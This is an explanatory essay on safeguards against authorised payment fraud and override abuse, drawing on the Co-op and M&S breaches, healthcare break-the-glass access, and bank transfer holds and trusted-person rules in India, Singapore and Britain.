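The bank could instead let a night officer release the payment, as long as the officer has not spoken to the daughter or the nurse. The officer looks up the hospital's number independently and asks for its account details. The hospital may refuse to discuss a patient, but it can confirm its own account. If the bank pays only that account, a fraudster gains nothing from the call. If the daughter was never there, the teacher can ask the hospital for a refund. The check might take half an hour, and the bank has to pay someone to be available at night.

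### Help desks

A different person adds little protection if the attacker can talk to that person too. A help desk that resets forgotten passwords is an override of this kind, because it lets in people who can't log in the normal way. In April 2025, attackers used impersonation to break into two large British retailers, the Co-op and Marks & Spencer.

Rob Elsey, the Co-op's chief digital information officer, described the start of the attack to British MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers posed as a colleague, answered several security questions correctly and got the colleague's account reset. They began to misuse it about an hour later. The Co-op's systems detected this within minutes and restricted the account. The company prevented the attackers from deploying ransomware, but not from copying members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

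Archie Norman, M&S's chairman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers had used "sophisticated impersonation" and that their entry had involved a third party. According to King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact*, the attackers seem to have tricked a contractor's support desk into resetting the password of a powerful account. M&S estimated that the attack would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries.

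An attacker can learn the answers to security questions. A help desk can instead call the employee back on the number in the staff directory, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request in person. It can also alert the employee through a channel that the password reset does not affect, and limit what the account can do for the next day. At the Co-op, such an alert would have given the real employee about an hour to object. The limit would inconvenience employees who had forgotten their password, but they could still read their email.

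### Going in person and keeping some money free

Hong Kong's banks let customers lock part of their savings. Nobody can transfer or withdraw the locked money until the customer has visited a branch and met an employee for an anti-scam check, according to *Money Safe*, a guide from the territory's banking regulator, HKMA. During a trial, 3,200 people locked up HK$1.6 billion, an average of HK$500,000 each, Ma reports in *All Hong Kong retail banks to offer anti-scam service*. All retail banks were due to offer the service by the end of 2025, according to HKMA's *Retail banks fully launch Money Safe* (2025).

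This check stops a thief with a stolen password, but a deceived customer can still pass it after making the journey and explaining the payment to an employee who has not heard the caller. The employee also needs to ask for evidence.

The teacher's branch is closed at nine in the evening, and the bank may take up to three working days to release the money. Banks may arrange a different check for customers who cannot come in. A fraudster would probably coach the teacher to claim to be ill, so the alternative should be at least as demanding as the branch visit.

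The HKMA advises customers to leave enough money unlocked for daily and unexpected needs. If the teacher keeps $2,000 unlocked, that much can go to the hospital tonight without anyone else's approval, and the rest can follow after a check. The bank can then guarantee that one evening's call costs the teacher no more than $2,000, even if the teacher believes every word.

The limit, like the threshold for a hold, has to apply to the total of all payments, and the allowance should refill slowly. If it refilled every day, fraudsters could take $60,000 in a month of calls. They may also learn to ask for exactly the unlocked amount, which could still cover the cost of cheap automated calls.

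### Acting now and explaining later

Many hospitals let clinicians open a restricted patient record immediately in an emergency and log the access for later review. This is often called "breaking the glass". It makes sense where delay could kill a patient and where the hospital can use the log to identify and punish a clinician who opens records out of curiosity. In the case of the teacher's payment, a later review would come too late to stop the money, and the threat of a penalty wouldn't deter someone who sincerely believes a daughter needs surgery.

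Even in healthcare, staff have often used emergency access for ordinary work. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access rules. Staff used these exceptions so often and so widely that they had become routine. Checking the log for misuse was not feasible because it was huge and many of the reasons recorded for access were preset or uninformative. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves to open records, and about half of 100,000 patient records had been opened this way.

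Australia's national health record system shows that a low rate of emergency overrides can be misleading. Patients can restrict access to their records, and healthcare providers can override the restriction if someone's health or safety is seriously threatened. The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2019 that monthly use of this override had risen from 80 to 205 in eight months. That was about 0.1% of all access to the system. But only 8.2% of uses of the override involved a record with any of the restrictions it was meant to bypass.

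The agency running the system asked for a written explanation every time. Some providers never replied, and some replies pointed to possible breaches of the law, but the agency had not reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

That regulator later surveyed clinics and pharmacies that had all used emergency access in 2022. OAIC's *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports that 65% of those that answered a question about their use of emergency access said they had not used it. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 that had a written policy on recording emergency access, almost half did not keep the records.

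More than 63% of respondents gave no reason that fitted an emergency, although this figure seems to include organisations that did not know they had used the function. Just 5% gave only unauthorised reasons. A common explanation was that the patient had consented, which can make access lawful but does not make it an emergency. Most of the known misuse therefore looks more like convenience than snooping, but so few organisations checked their logs that some snooping could have gone unnoticed.

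Convenience also explains many overrides of hospital medicine cabinets, in which a nurse takes a drug before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, lists queues and confusion about the rules among the likely causes. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions on time. Restricting fewer things can also reduce overrides. The American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* recommends that health systems stop putting a break-the-glass barrier on every employee's patient record and use it only for employees who ask.

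### Signs that an override has become routine

The simplest sign is the share of covered cases in which people use the override. A designer should compare it with an independent estimate of how often emergencies happen, because even a small percentage can be far too high. In the Australian system, only about 0.1% of records had an access code, so emergency use in 0.1% of all access would make sense only if staff opened restricted records about as often as other records, and nearly always in an emergency. A company that holds 1,000 payments a month and can recall three real emergencies in the past year should not be granting 60 overrides a month.

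Repeated use by the same people is another sign. If one manager approves 40 of those 60 overrides, colleagues may have learned whom to ask. But the manager's job may involve more emergencies than most, as an emergency doctor's does, so it is fairer to compare people who do similar work. The company should also count overrides by requester and recipient. If several urgent payments go to the same new account, the company should call the account's owner and whoever requested the payments.

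If 50 forms all give the same reason, "urgent business need", the approvers have probably stopped asking what the need was. Software can easily find identical entries, but varied wording is no longer reassuring, because a chatbot can write 50 different explanations in seconds. The form should therefore ask for details of the approver's call, as the reconfirmation of a held payment does. Informative reasons also help to improve the rule. Rostad and Edsberg found that those in their hospital's log gave clues to how staff could get the access they needed without an exception.

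These counts will miss a fraudster who needs only one override. Someone other than the approver should therefore review every large override the next morning, when the bank may still be able to recover the money.

### Waiting before a safeguard comes off

An attacker who can't get an exception can ask the victim to switch off the safeguard. If a hold lasts H hours and a customer can disable it after R hours, the real delay is the smaller of H and R. A 24-hour hold that the teacher can turn off immediately in the app's settings provides no delay.

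The wait before removing a safeguard should be at least as long as the delay it provides. The same applies to anything that weakens it, such as raising a payment limit or replacing the phone number the bank uses for checks. Changes that strengthen it can take effect at once.

Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes a one-hour delay before someone can change critical settings, including the one that turns the protection off. By default, the delay applies only away from familiar places such as home or work. This helps when a phone is snatched in the street, but it would be useless against a fraudster who calls the teacher at home. Owners can choose to have the delay everywhere, though this is less convenient. The default can also go wrong. A user quoted in *Stolen Device Protection May Protect You From Accessing Your Own Device* complains that the phone repeatedly failed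 to recognise their home as familiar.

Google designed a longer wait specifically for people under pressure from a caller. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, explains that fraudsters stay on the phone while they coach victims to disable security settings and install malicious apps. Users who want apps from developers Google has not verified must now do the following:

1. Turn on the developer settings.
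2. Confirm that nobody is coaching them.
3. Restart the phone, which cuts off calls and remote access, and unlock it again.
4. Wait a day, then confirm the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. Choose whether to allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

At the second step, a coached victim may give whatever answer the caller suggests, and the caller can ring back after the restart. The one-day wait is harder to get round. Its main weakness is the indefinite option, because a user who chooses it won't have to wait when the next fraudster calls.

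Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android’s controversial new sideloading flow* (2026) reports that the feature began to reach phones in August 2026. ADB, a tool for installing apps from a computer, is exempt, so fraudsters may try to coach victims through using it instead. In an earlier poll of more than 7,300 of the site's readers, 79% thought the new rules either harmed Android's openness or were overkill. Those readers are probably more technical than most phone owners, but they are also the people who will have honest reasons to go through the wait.

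This kind of wait doesn't help the daughter tonight, though the teacher could raise the payment limit before a planned operation.

### When waiting could cost a life

Strict rules will eventually hurt someone in a real emergency, but an easy override would also attract fraud. Suppose a bank's rules would hold 10,000 payments, of which five are real emergencies and one is fraudulent. The fraudster will claim an emergency too, so one override request in six is fraudulent, compared with one payment in 10,000. A check that would be excessive for ordinary payments is therefore reasonable for override requests.

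Whether the teacher should have to wait half an hour depends on what could happen in that time. If the daughter could die, a one-in-six chance of losing $8,000 is clearly worth taking. This is the best argument for letting people send a limited sum at once, and for setting that limit with medical emergencies in mind. It does not justify releasing two million dollars for the clerk's secret acquisition, because the company risks only money by waiting and could lose far more by paying.

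Many emergencies also call for stopping something, and stopping it shouldn't require an override. The Co-op's staff spent the first day of the attack locking accounts, and by the Sunday they had restricted remote access. A rule that made them wait for a second approval would have helped the attackers.

Preparation can reduce the need for overrides. Nick Folland, the general counsel of M&S, advised other companies to make sure they could run on pen and paper while their systems were down. A company that can do this has less reason to rush a risky reset. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the Co-op's general counsel, said its most useful preparation had been settling how people would make decisions under pressure.

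A bank can prepare in the same way by deciding who may release money at night, how much, and after which checks. Even then, the teacher may have used up the allowance, or the hospital may not answer its phone. The night officer will have to weigh the risk of fraud against the risk that someone dies, and should have the authority to pay the hospital's published account without waiting for an answer.

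## A worked example: protecting bank transfers in India, Singapore and Britain

The night officer's bank is imaginary, but real banks already delay some transfers to protect customers like the teacher. India, Singapore and Britain differ on which transfers to delay and who may release them.

### Fraud that the customer approves

Authorised payment fraud, in which the deceived customer makes the transfer, is hard for a bank to detect because the phone, login and security checks are all genuine. Gan (2026), who chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the country's central bank), concedes in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that even sophisticated detection systems struggle to tell these transfers from honest ones.

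Payment fraud in India and Singapore now usually involves transfers that customers make themselves. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from April, calls account takeovers "negligible" and attributes most fraud to transfers that customers approve. Indians reported 2.8 million digital payment frauds in 2025, worth ₹229 billion, compared with 260,000 worth ₹5.5 billion in 2021. In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force.

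### India's proposed hour

The Reserve Bank's paper proposed a one-hour hold on transfers above ₹10,000 (about US$100). The customer's bank would set the money aside, and the customer could cancel for any reason. If the transfer looked unusual, the bank could explain its suspicion and ask the customer to confirm. Otherwise the money would go out when the hour ended. The hold would not apply to payments to merchants, recurring payments or cheques.

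Transfers above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the value. Based on the totals for 2025, the average loss is about ₹179,000 above the threshold and ₹2,200 below it. Extending the hold to smaller transfers would delay many honest payments to prevent small losses.

The same reasoning could support a higher threshold, since transfers above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92% of the value. The threshold also applied to each transfer, not to the total, so a fraudster could get ₹100,000 in 11 transfers of about ₹9,100 without any wait.

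The proposal would also let customers skip the one-hour delay by whitelisting a transfer or recipient, which exempts it. The Reserve Bank of India warned that fraudsters might persuade victims to do this, but it proposed no wait before whitelisting took effect. A fraudster could therefore ask for the exemption and the money in the same call.

An hour is also short compared with how long some frauds last. In a "digital arrest", fraudsters posing as police officers accuse someone of a crime and keep the victim on a video call, sometimes for days. A victim who expects to be watched all night by a supposed police officer will probably still be obeying after an hour. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) cites more than 21,900 complaints of this kind between January and August 2026, involving over ₹6.47 billion, or about ₹295,000 per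 complaint on average.

### A trusted person who must say yes

The April paper's other main proposal was to require a trusted person's approval for transfers above ₹50,000. It would have applied automatically to customers aged 70 or over and to people with disabilities, and other customers could have chosen it. Those covered could have opted out after a 24-hour wait. The default was still broad, because many disabilities don't affect how easily someone falls for a fraud. The Reserve Bank asked for views on whether it should cover every disabled customer.

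In November 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft rules that rely much more on customers' choices. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that it had dropped the compulsory hour and now offered the trusted person to all customers, on a voluntary basis. IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) quotes the draft at length. A covered transfer would work as follows:

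1. The customer orders a transfer above a threshold that the customer has chosen.
2. The bank sends the trusted person the amount, the recipient's name, account number and mobile number, and any note the customer typed.
3. The trusted person has one hour to approve.
4. If the trusted person refuses or doesn't reply, the bank rejects the transfer.

The payment therefore doesn't go through if nobody responds, whereas under the one-hour hold proposed in April it would have. The bank also contacts the trusted person itself, which helps when a scammer posing as a police officer has forbidden the victim to tell anyone. In some other countries, a trusted person has less power. The Reserve Bank of India notes that in Ireland a bank may call a customer's trusted contact if it suspects fraud, but the contact can't decide anything. Singapore's state pension fund introduced trusted contacts in February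 2026, and they only receive copies of important notifications (Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*).

The teacher could nominate a brother, who would get a message at nine in the evening about a transfer of $8,000 to an unfamiliar account. He might phone his niece and learn that she is well, or he might phone the teacher, who believes the story about the accident and would repeat it. The customer's note may also prime him, as nurses can prime each other during a double check. A bank could reduce this risk by telling trusted persons to check the reason for a payment with someone other than the customer. If the brother is asleep, even a genuine payment to a hospital won't go through that night.

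Under the draft, a trusted person can't see the balance or operate the account, but a controlling relative in that role could still learn about large transfers and block them. Both people have to consent, and the customer can change the arrangement. Yadav (2026), in *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts*, reports that activation and changes would take effect only after 24 hours, so a fraudster could not replace the brother during one evening's call.

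The largest gap is that the trusted person has no say over transfers through UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, which Indians use to send money instantly from their phones. The April proposals exempted UPI payments to merchants, but the November draft exempts all UPI transfers from this check, along with other payments to merchants and recurring payments. A fraudster who learns that a transfer needs the brother's approval can ask the teacher to send the money by UPI instead.

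Customers could partly close this gap by setting their own limits. MK's *RBI draft* lists the limits they could set under the same rules, including a daily total for each payment channel. A teacher who nominated a brother could also set a low daily limit for UPI. The bank should suggest this when the customer signs up, because few people would think of it.

According to Yadav, the draft exempts small finance banks, payments banks, regional rural banks and local area banks. Comments are open until 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would start on 1 July 2027, so India has no results to judge yet.

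### The stop switch

The draft also requires banks to offer a stop switch, which blocks all future payments the customer initiates. It also blocks new standing instructions and stops anyone from registering the account on a new UPI app. The account can still receive money, and existing recurring payments, loan instalments and bank charges continue, so a customer who uses the switch in a panic won't miss a loan payment.

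The switch does not recover money that has already gone, and it helps only someone who has begun to suspect a fraud. It would be most useful in a fraud with many payments, such as Arup's 15 transfers, where someone who became suspicious partway through could stop the remaining payments. It also lets customers act on a suspicion without first convincing a bank employee.

A fraudster can respond by persuading the customer to turn payments back on. According to MK, turning them back on would require authentication at least as strong as the customer used to activate the switch, and banks could add a cooling-off period. Authentication alone would not stop a deceived customer, who can supply the right fingerprint or password. Singapore's pension fund is stricter with members aged 55 and over, who can lock their accounts at once but must visit in person or call a hotline to unlock them.

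A customer who chooses none of these controls gets little extra protection. The draft switches off digital payments on new accounts until the customer asks for them, but the teacher's account is decades old. Business Standard argues that customer controls alone can't address manipulation and that banks must also detect and stop suspicious transfers. It reports that India's Supreme Court recently pushed banks toward doing this while hearing a digital-arrest case.

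### Singapore's hold without an opt-out

Singapore's rule protects even customers who have never thought about fraud. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes the rule, which covers personal accounts with at least S$50,000 (about US$38,700) at the seven largest retail banks. If a digital transfer, together with withdrawals over the previous 24 hours, would take out more than half of the balance, the bank either holds the transfer for 24 hours or rejects it. The bank does the same with later transfers from that account.

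Customers can cancel a held transfer; otherwise, the money goes out after 24 hours. They can't opt out of the rule, according to the *Shared Responsibility Framework*, a guide from OCBC, one of the seven banks. They can't approve a recipient in advance either. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) says this is for customers' own safety, although it also means that someone buying a home can't complete the wait ahead of time. Banks do exempt recurring payments and bills from recognised organisations.

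Some customers asked the banks to exempt transfers to their own accounts elsewhere. *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response* (Ong-Ang and Chew, 2025) gives two reasons why the banks refused: fraudsters have moved money between a victim's own accounts before taking it, and a bank can't verify who owns an account at another bank. Both are good reasons to be wary of exemptions that look harmless.

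The threshold leaves larger gaps. Kelvin Law, an accounting and finance academic, predicted in CNA's *Banks could hold or stop transfers to fight fraud* that people would transfer just under half, say 49%. A patient fraudster could use this to empty an account of S$100,000:

1. On the first day the victim sends S$49,000, which leaves S$51,000.
2. More than 24 hours later the victim sends 49% of what remains, which leaves about S$26,000.
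3. The balance is now below S$50,000, so the rule no longer covers the account, and the rest can go the next day.

The rule therefore guarantees only that more than half of a large balance can't leave digitally within a day without a delay or the customer's verification. The delay still helps, because a fraud that takes three days gives the victim longer to discover it. But the rule doesn't cover the teacher's $8,000 (about S$10,000), which is well under half of an account holding S$60,000. The threshold also applies to each account separately, so the rule protects none of the S$180,000 that someone holds in four accounts of S$45,000.

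The arrangements for early release work much better against phishing than against scams that trick customers into making transfers themselves. Singapore's framework originally addressed phishing, in which a thief obtains a customer's login details and moves the money. At OCBC, customers can release a held transfer at a cash machine with their card and PIN, which a remote thief doesn't have. But a scammer can coach a deceived customer over the phone to go to the machine and release the transfer.

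The police also report that some victims hand their bank cards to a fraudster's courier and tell the fraudster the PIN. Someone with both might be able to release the transfer without the victim. A conversation with a bank employee who asks for evidence would be a better check.

### Britain's delay on suspicion

British banks normally have to deliver a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take longer when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has acted dishonestly. A draft of the rule, the UK government's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, gives a bank until the end of the next business day to establish those grounds. Under the draft, the delay must end by the close of the fourth business day after the order, or sooner if the bank finishes its enquiries.

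The Reserve Bank of India describes this as a delay of up to 72 hours, which matches the three extra business days. The delay can be longer in calendar days. If the teacher orders a transfer on Friday, the bank has until the end of Monday to establish its suspicion and until the end of Thursday to decide.

The bank has to use this time to contact the customer or others who may know more, such as the police. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, confirms that the bank may also try to talk the customer out of paying. The British delay is more useful than a wait alone because it brings in someone who knows how frauds work and hasn't heard the caller.

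The weakness is that the bank must suspect something before it can delay a payment, and even then the rule doesn't require a delay. The authority says that an unusual payment justifies asking questions but isn't in itself grounds for suspicion. An earlier draft of its guidance listed warning signs. Banks objected that the list would go out of date and might lead them to delay any payment that showed a single sign, so the authority removed it. Because there is no published threshold, fraudsters can't keep payments just below it, but customers can't know which transfers the bank will delay either.

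British banks have a financial reason to use the power, because since October 2024 they have had to reimburse many victims of authorised payment fraud. When they delay a payment, they owe the customer any interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not compensation for wider losses, such as an investment the customer could not make in time.

| Rule | What triggers it | What happens if the customer does nothing | Main gap |
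|---|---|---|---|
| India, April 2026 proposal | A transfer above ₹10,000 | The money goes out after an hour | Customers can exempt a transfer during the fraud |
| India, November 2026 draft | A transfer above a threshold the customer chose | The transfer fails unless the trusted person approves it within an hour | UPI, and customers who never sign up |
| Singapore | More than half of at least S$50,000 leaves within 24 hours | The money goes out after 24 hours, unless the bank rejected the transfer | Cash, smaller balances and transfers just under half |
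| Britain | The bank reasonably suspects fraud | The bank decides by the end of the fourth business day | Frauds the bank doesn't suspect |

### When a hold is worth its cost

The earlier comparison of benefits and costs becomes more useful when a bank applies it only to the transfers a rule holds. Let f be the fraudulent share of held transfers, s the share of victims who then cancel, L the average loss and c the average cost of the delay to an honest payer. The hold is worthwhile if

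f · s · L > (1 − f) · c.

The left side is the average saving per held transfer, and the right side is the average cost. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the test and do not estimate any country's results.

| Invented rule | f | s | L | c | Saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour for most transfers | 0.05% | 10% | $5,000 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 24 hours when an account empties quickly | 1% | 20% | $60,000 | $30 | $120 | $29.70 |
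| Several days when the bank suspects fraud | 25% | 50% | $20,000 | $100 | $2,500 | $75 |

Each delay under the one-hour hold costs only 50 cents, but the hold fails because nearly every transfer it delays is legitimate. If twice as many victims cancelled, it would break even. The 24-hour hold passes easily even though 99 of every 100 held transfers are legitimate. With the same values for s, L and c, it would still pass if only one in 350 held transfers were fraudulent. Gan told Singapore's parliament that a "substantial number" of flagged transactions turn out to be legitimate, but that alone doesn't show that the rule is a mistake.

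The test also doesn't show which rule prevents the most fraud. Suppose the bank holds 400 transfers a year under the suspicion rule, with a net benefit of $2,425 each, and 20,000 under the 24-hour rule, with a net benefit of about $90 each. The yearly net benefit is then $970,000 for the suspicion rule and about $1.8 million for the 24-hour rule. A bank that judged the rules only by how often a hold caught a fraudster would choose the one that saves less money.

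Because c is an average, it doesn't show when a delay seriously harms a few customers. If one honest payer in 1,000 loses $10,000 because a house purchase falls through, that adds $10 to c, although the other 999 may barely notice the delay. British banks pay only part of such costs, so they may hold too many transfers if they count only what they pay. A regulator applying the test should count the customer's full loss.

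The value of s is the hardest to know, and a caller who stays in touch with the victim can push it towards zero. By 1 February 2026, Singapore's police had issued 12 orders restricting the banking of victims who still believed a fraudster after officers had spoken to them (Singapore Police Force). Those cases are few, but they show that some victims will not cancel however clearly somebody warns them.

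### Singapore's falling losses

Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, compared with the first half of 2025. The number of cases fell by 14.4%, and cases with losses of at least S$100,000 fell by 24.5%. We would expect this pattern if the hold worked, because a rule that covers only large balances should reduce the largest losses most.

The dates also allow a before-and-after comparison. The hold began at all seven banks in October 2025, though Fintech News Singapore reports that one of them, DBS, had introduced its version in June. Almost all of the first half of 2025 therefore predates the hold.

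But many other things changed between the two periods. Singapore began restricting the bank accounts and phone lines of people who had helped fraudsters, introduced caning for scam offences and limited each person to ten monthly-contract SIM cards. The police disrupted thousands of phone lines and websites. Scam losses had also been falling before the hold, so some of the later fall might have happened without it.

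The breakdown of losses doesn't show whether the hold reduced them. Losses of cryptocurrency from victims' own wallets fell by S$49.4 million, more than half of the total fall of S$89.6 million. The police suggest that their cryptocurrency tracing team and public education may have contributed. The hold may have helped too, since victims often fund a cryptocurrency account from a bank account. But losses from business email compromise rose by S$37.8 million, and the hold covers only personal accounts. Without that category, losses fell by about 26%.

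The latest total may also rise as more victims come forward. In August 2025 the police put losses for the first half of that year at S$456.4 million, 12.6% less than a year earlier. They have since raised that figure to S$500.2 million, which reduces the fall to 4.3%. If the figure for 2026 grows by the same proportion, it will reach about S$450 million, and the fall will shrink from 17.9% to about 10%.

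Older people seem to have gained little. The average loss per victim aged 65 or over rose from S$35,374 to S$42,347, while their share of victims fell slightly. Assuming one victim per case, older victims' combined losses stayed at a little over S$100 million, while everyone else's fell by more than a fifth. The hold may still have prevented larger losses among older customers, but the fall in the national total does not show that it did.

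### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Displacement occurs when attackers move to a route that a safeguard does not cover. Singapore's hold covers digital transfers but not withdrawals at branches and cash machines. The Singapore Police Force reports that people posing as officials tell victims to deposit cash into accounts through machines, or to hand over cash, gold and luxury watches. A customer whose transfer is on hold can cancel it, withdraw the money and give it to a courier, and the bank's records will show a successful cancellation.

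The police's annual brief on 2025 lists newer methods used by people impersonating officials, including cryptocurrency and accounts at payment companies outside the seven banks. The police call these methods a continuing trend, so the hold may not have caused them. Evidence that it did would have to include whether the methods became more common among customers whose transfers the banks had held.

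Banks that responded to Britain's consultation worried about a similar problem, that a customer who still trusts the fraudster when a bank refuses the payment may send the money through another bank. This is a good argument for using the delay to change the customer's mind, because a customer who understands the fraud won't look for another route.

To include displacement in the cost test, let d be the share of victims who cancel but later pay the same fraudster in another way. The saving becomes f · s · (1 − d) · L. In the invented example of the 24-hour hold, if half of them do so, the saving falls from $120 to $60, which is still twice the cost. The hold stops being worthwhile only when about three-quarters do. Displacement therefore weakens a safeguard but does not necessarily make it useless, especially if the new route is slower or forces the fraudster to send someone to collect the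 money.

### Evidence from American states

Singapore's major banks all introduced the hold at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. American state laws allow a better comparison. If a financial firm suspects that someone is exploiting an older client, many states let it delay the client's payments and tell the authorities. The states passed these laws in different years, so researchers can use the method that Luca and colleagues applied to handgun waiting periods.

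Researchers have to choose carefully which outcome to measure, though, because a law under which firms report their suspicions can increase recorded cases even while it reduces the money stolen. Losses would be a better measure, but relatives and victims often conceal them.

Congress is also considering longer holds for customers of any age. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Give Banks Time to Investigate Suspicious Checks* (2026) reports that Representative Young Kim introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let banks extend holds on suspicious cheques and wire transfers while they investigate. Current law requires them to release funds within a set time even if they suspect fraud. Congress could start the rule at different times in different places to allow comparisons between states, which would not be possible if the change applied to every state on the same day.

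### What a bank should measure

A bank can learn much more from its own records than from national totals. It should measure the following:

- The share of held transfers that customers later report as fraud. The bank should update this figure for at least a year, since Singapore's revised totals suggest that many reports arrive late.
- The share of victims who cancel, and what made them do it. A customer who cancelled after talking to a daughter suggests a different improvement from one who cancelled after reading a warning on the screen.
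- The effect of the default. The bank could randomly assign held transfers either to go out automatically or to lapse unless the customer reconfirms them. This would provide the direct comparison that research on cooling-off periods lacks.
- What happens on either side of the threshold. Customers who withdraw 48% of their balance in a day probably resemble those who withdraw 52%, so a difference in their losses would be good evidence of what the hold does. If an unusual number of transfers stop at 49%, however, people are adjusting to the rule and the comparison is no longer fair.
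- The cost to honest customers, including late fees, lost purchases and time spent getting a transfer released. Complaints alone will miss people who gave up.
- How many early releases turn out to be fraudulent, with separate figures for cash machines, telephone calls and branches. If most come through cash machines, a card and PIN are not enough.
- How often trusted persons approve, refuse or fail to answer, and how many frauds they approve. A trusted person who approves every request within seconds is probably not checking.
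- Frauds that the rule never held. A British bank needs this figure especially, because its records of delayed payments contain only the frauds it suspected.
- Where the money goes after a cancellation. For the next month, the bank can watch for large cash withdrawals and transfers to new accounts. It will need other banks' help to find customers who paid the fraudster from an account elsewhere.
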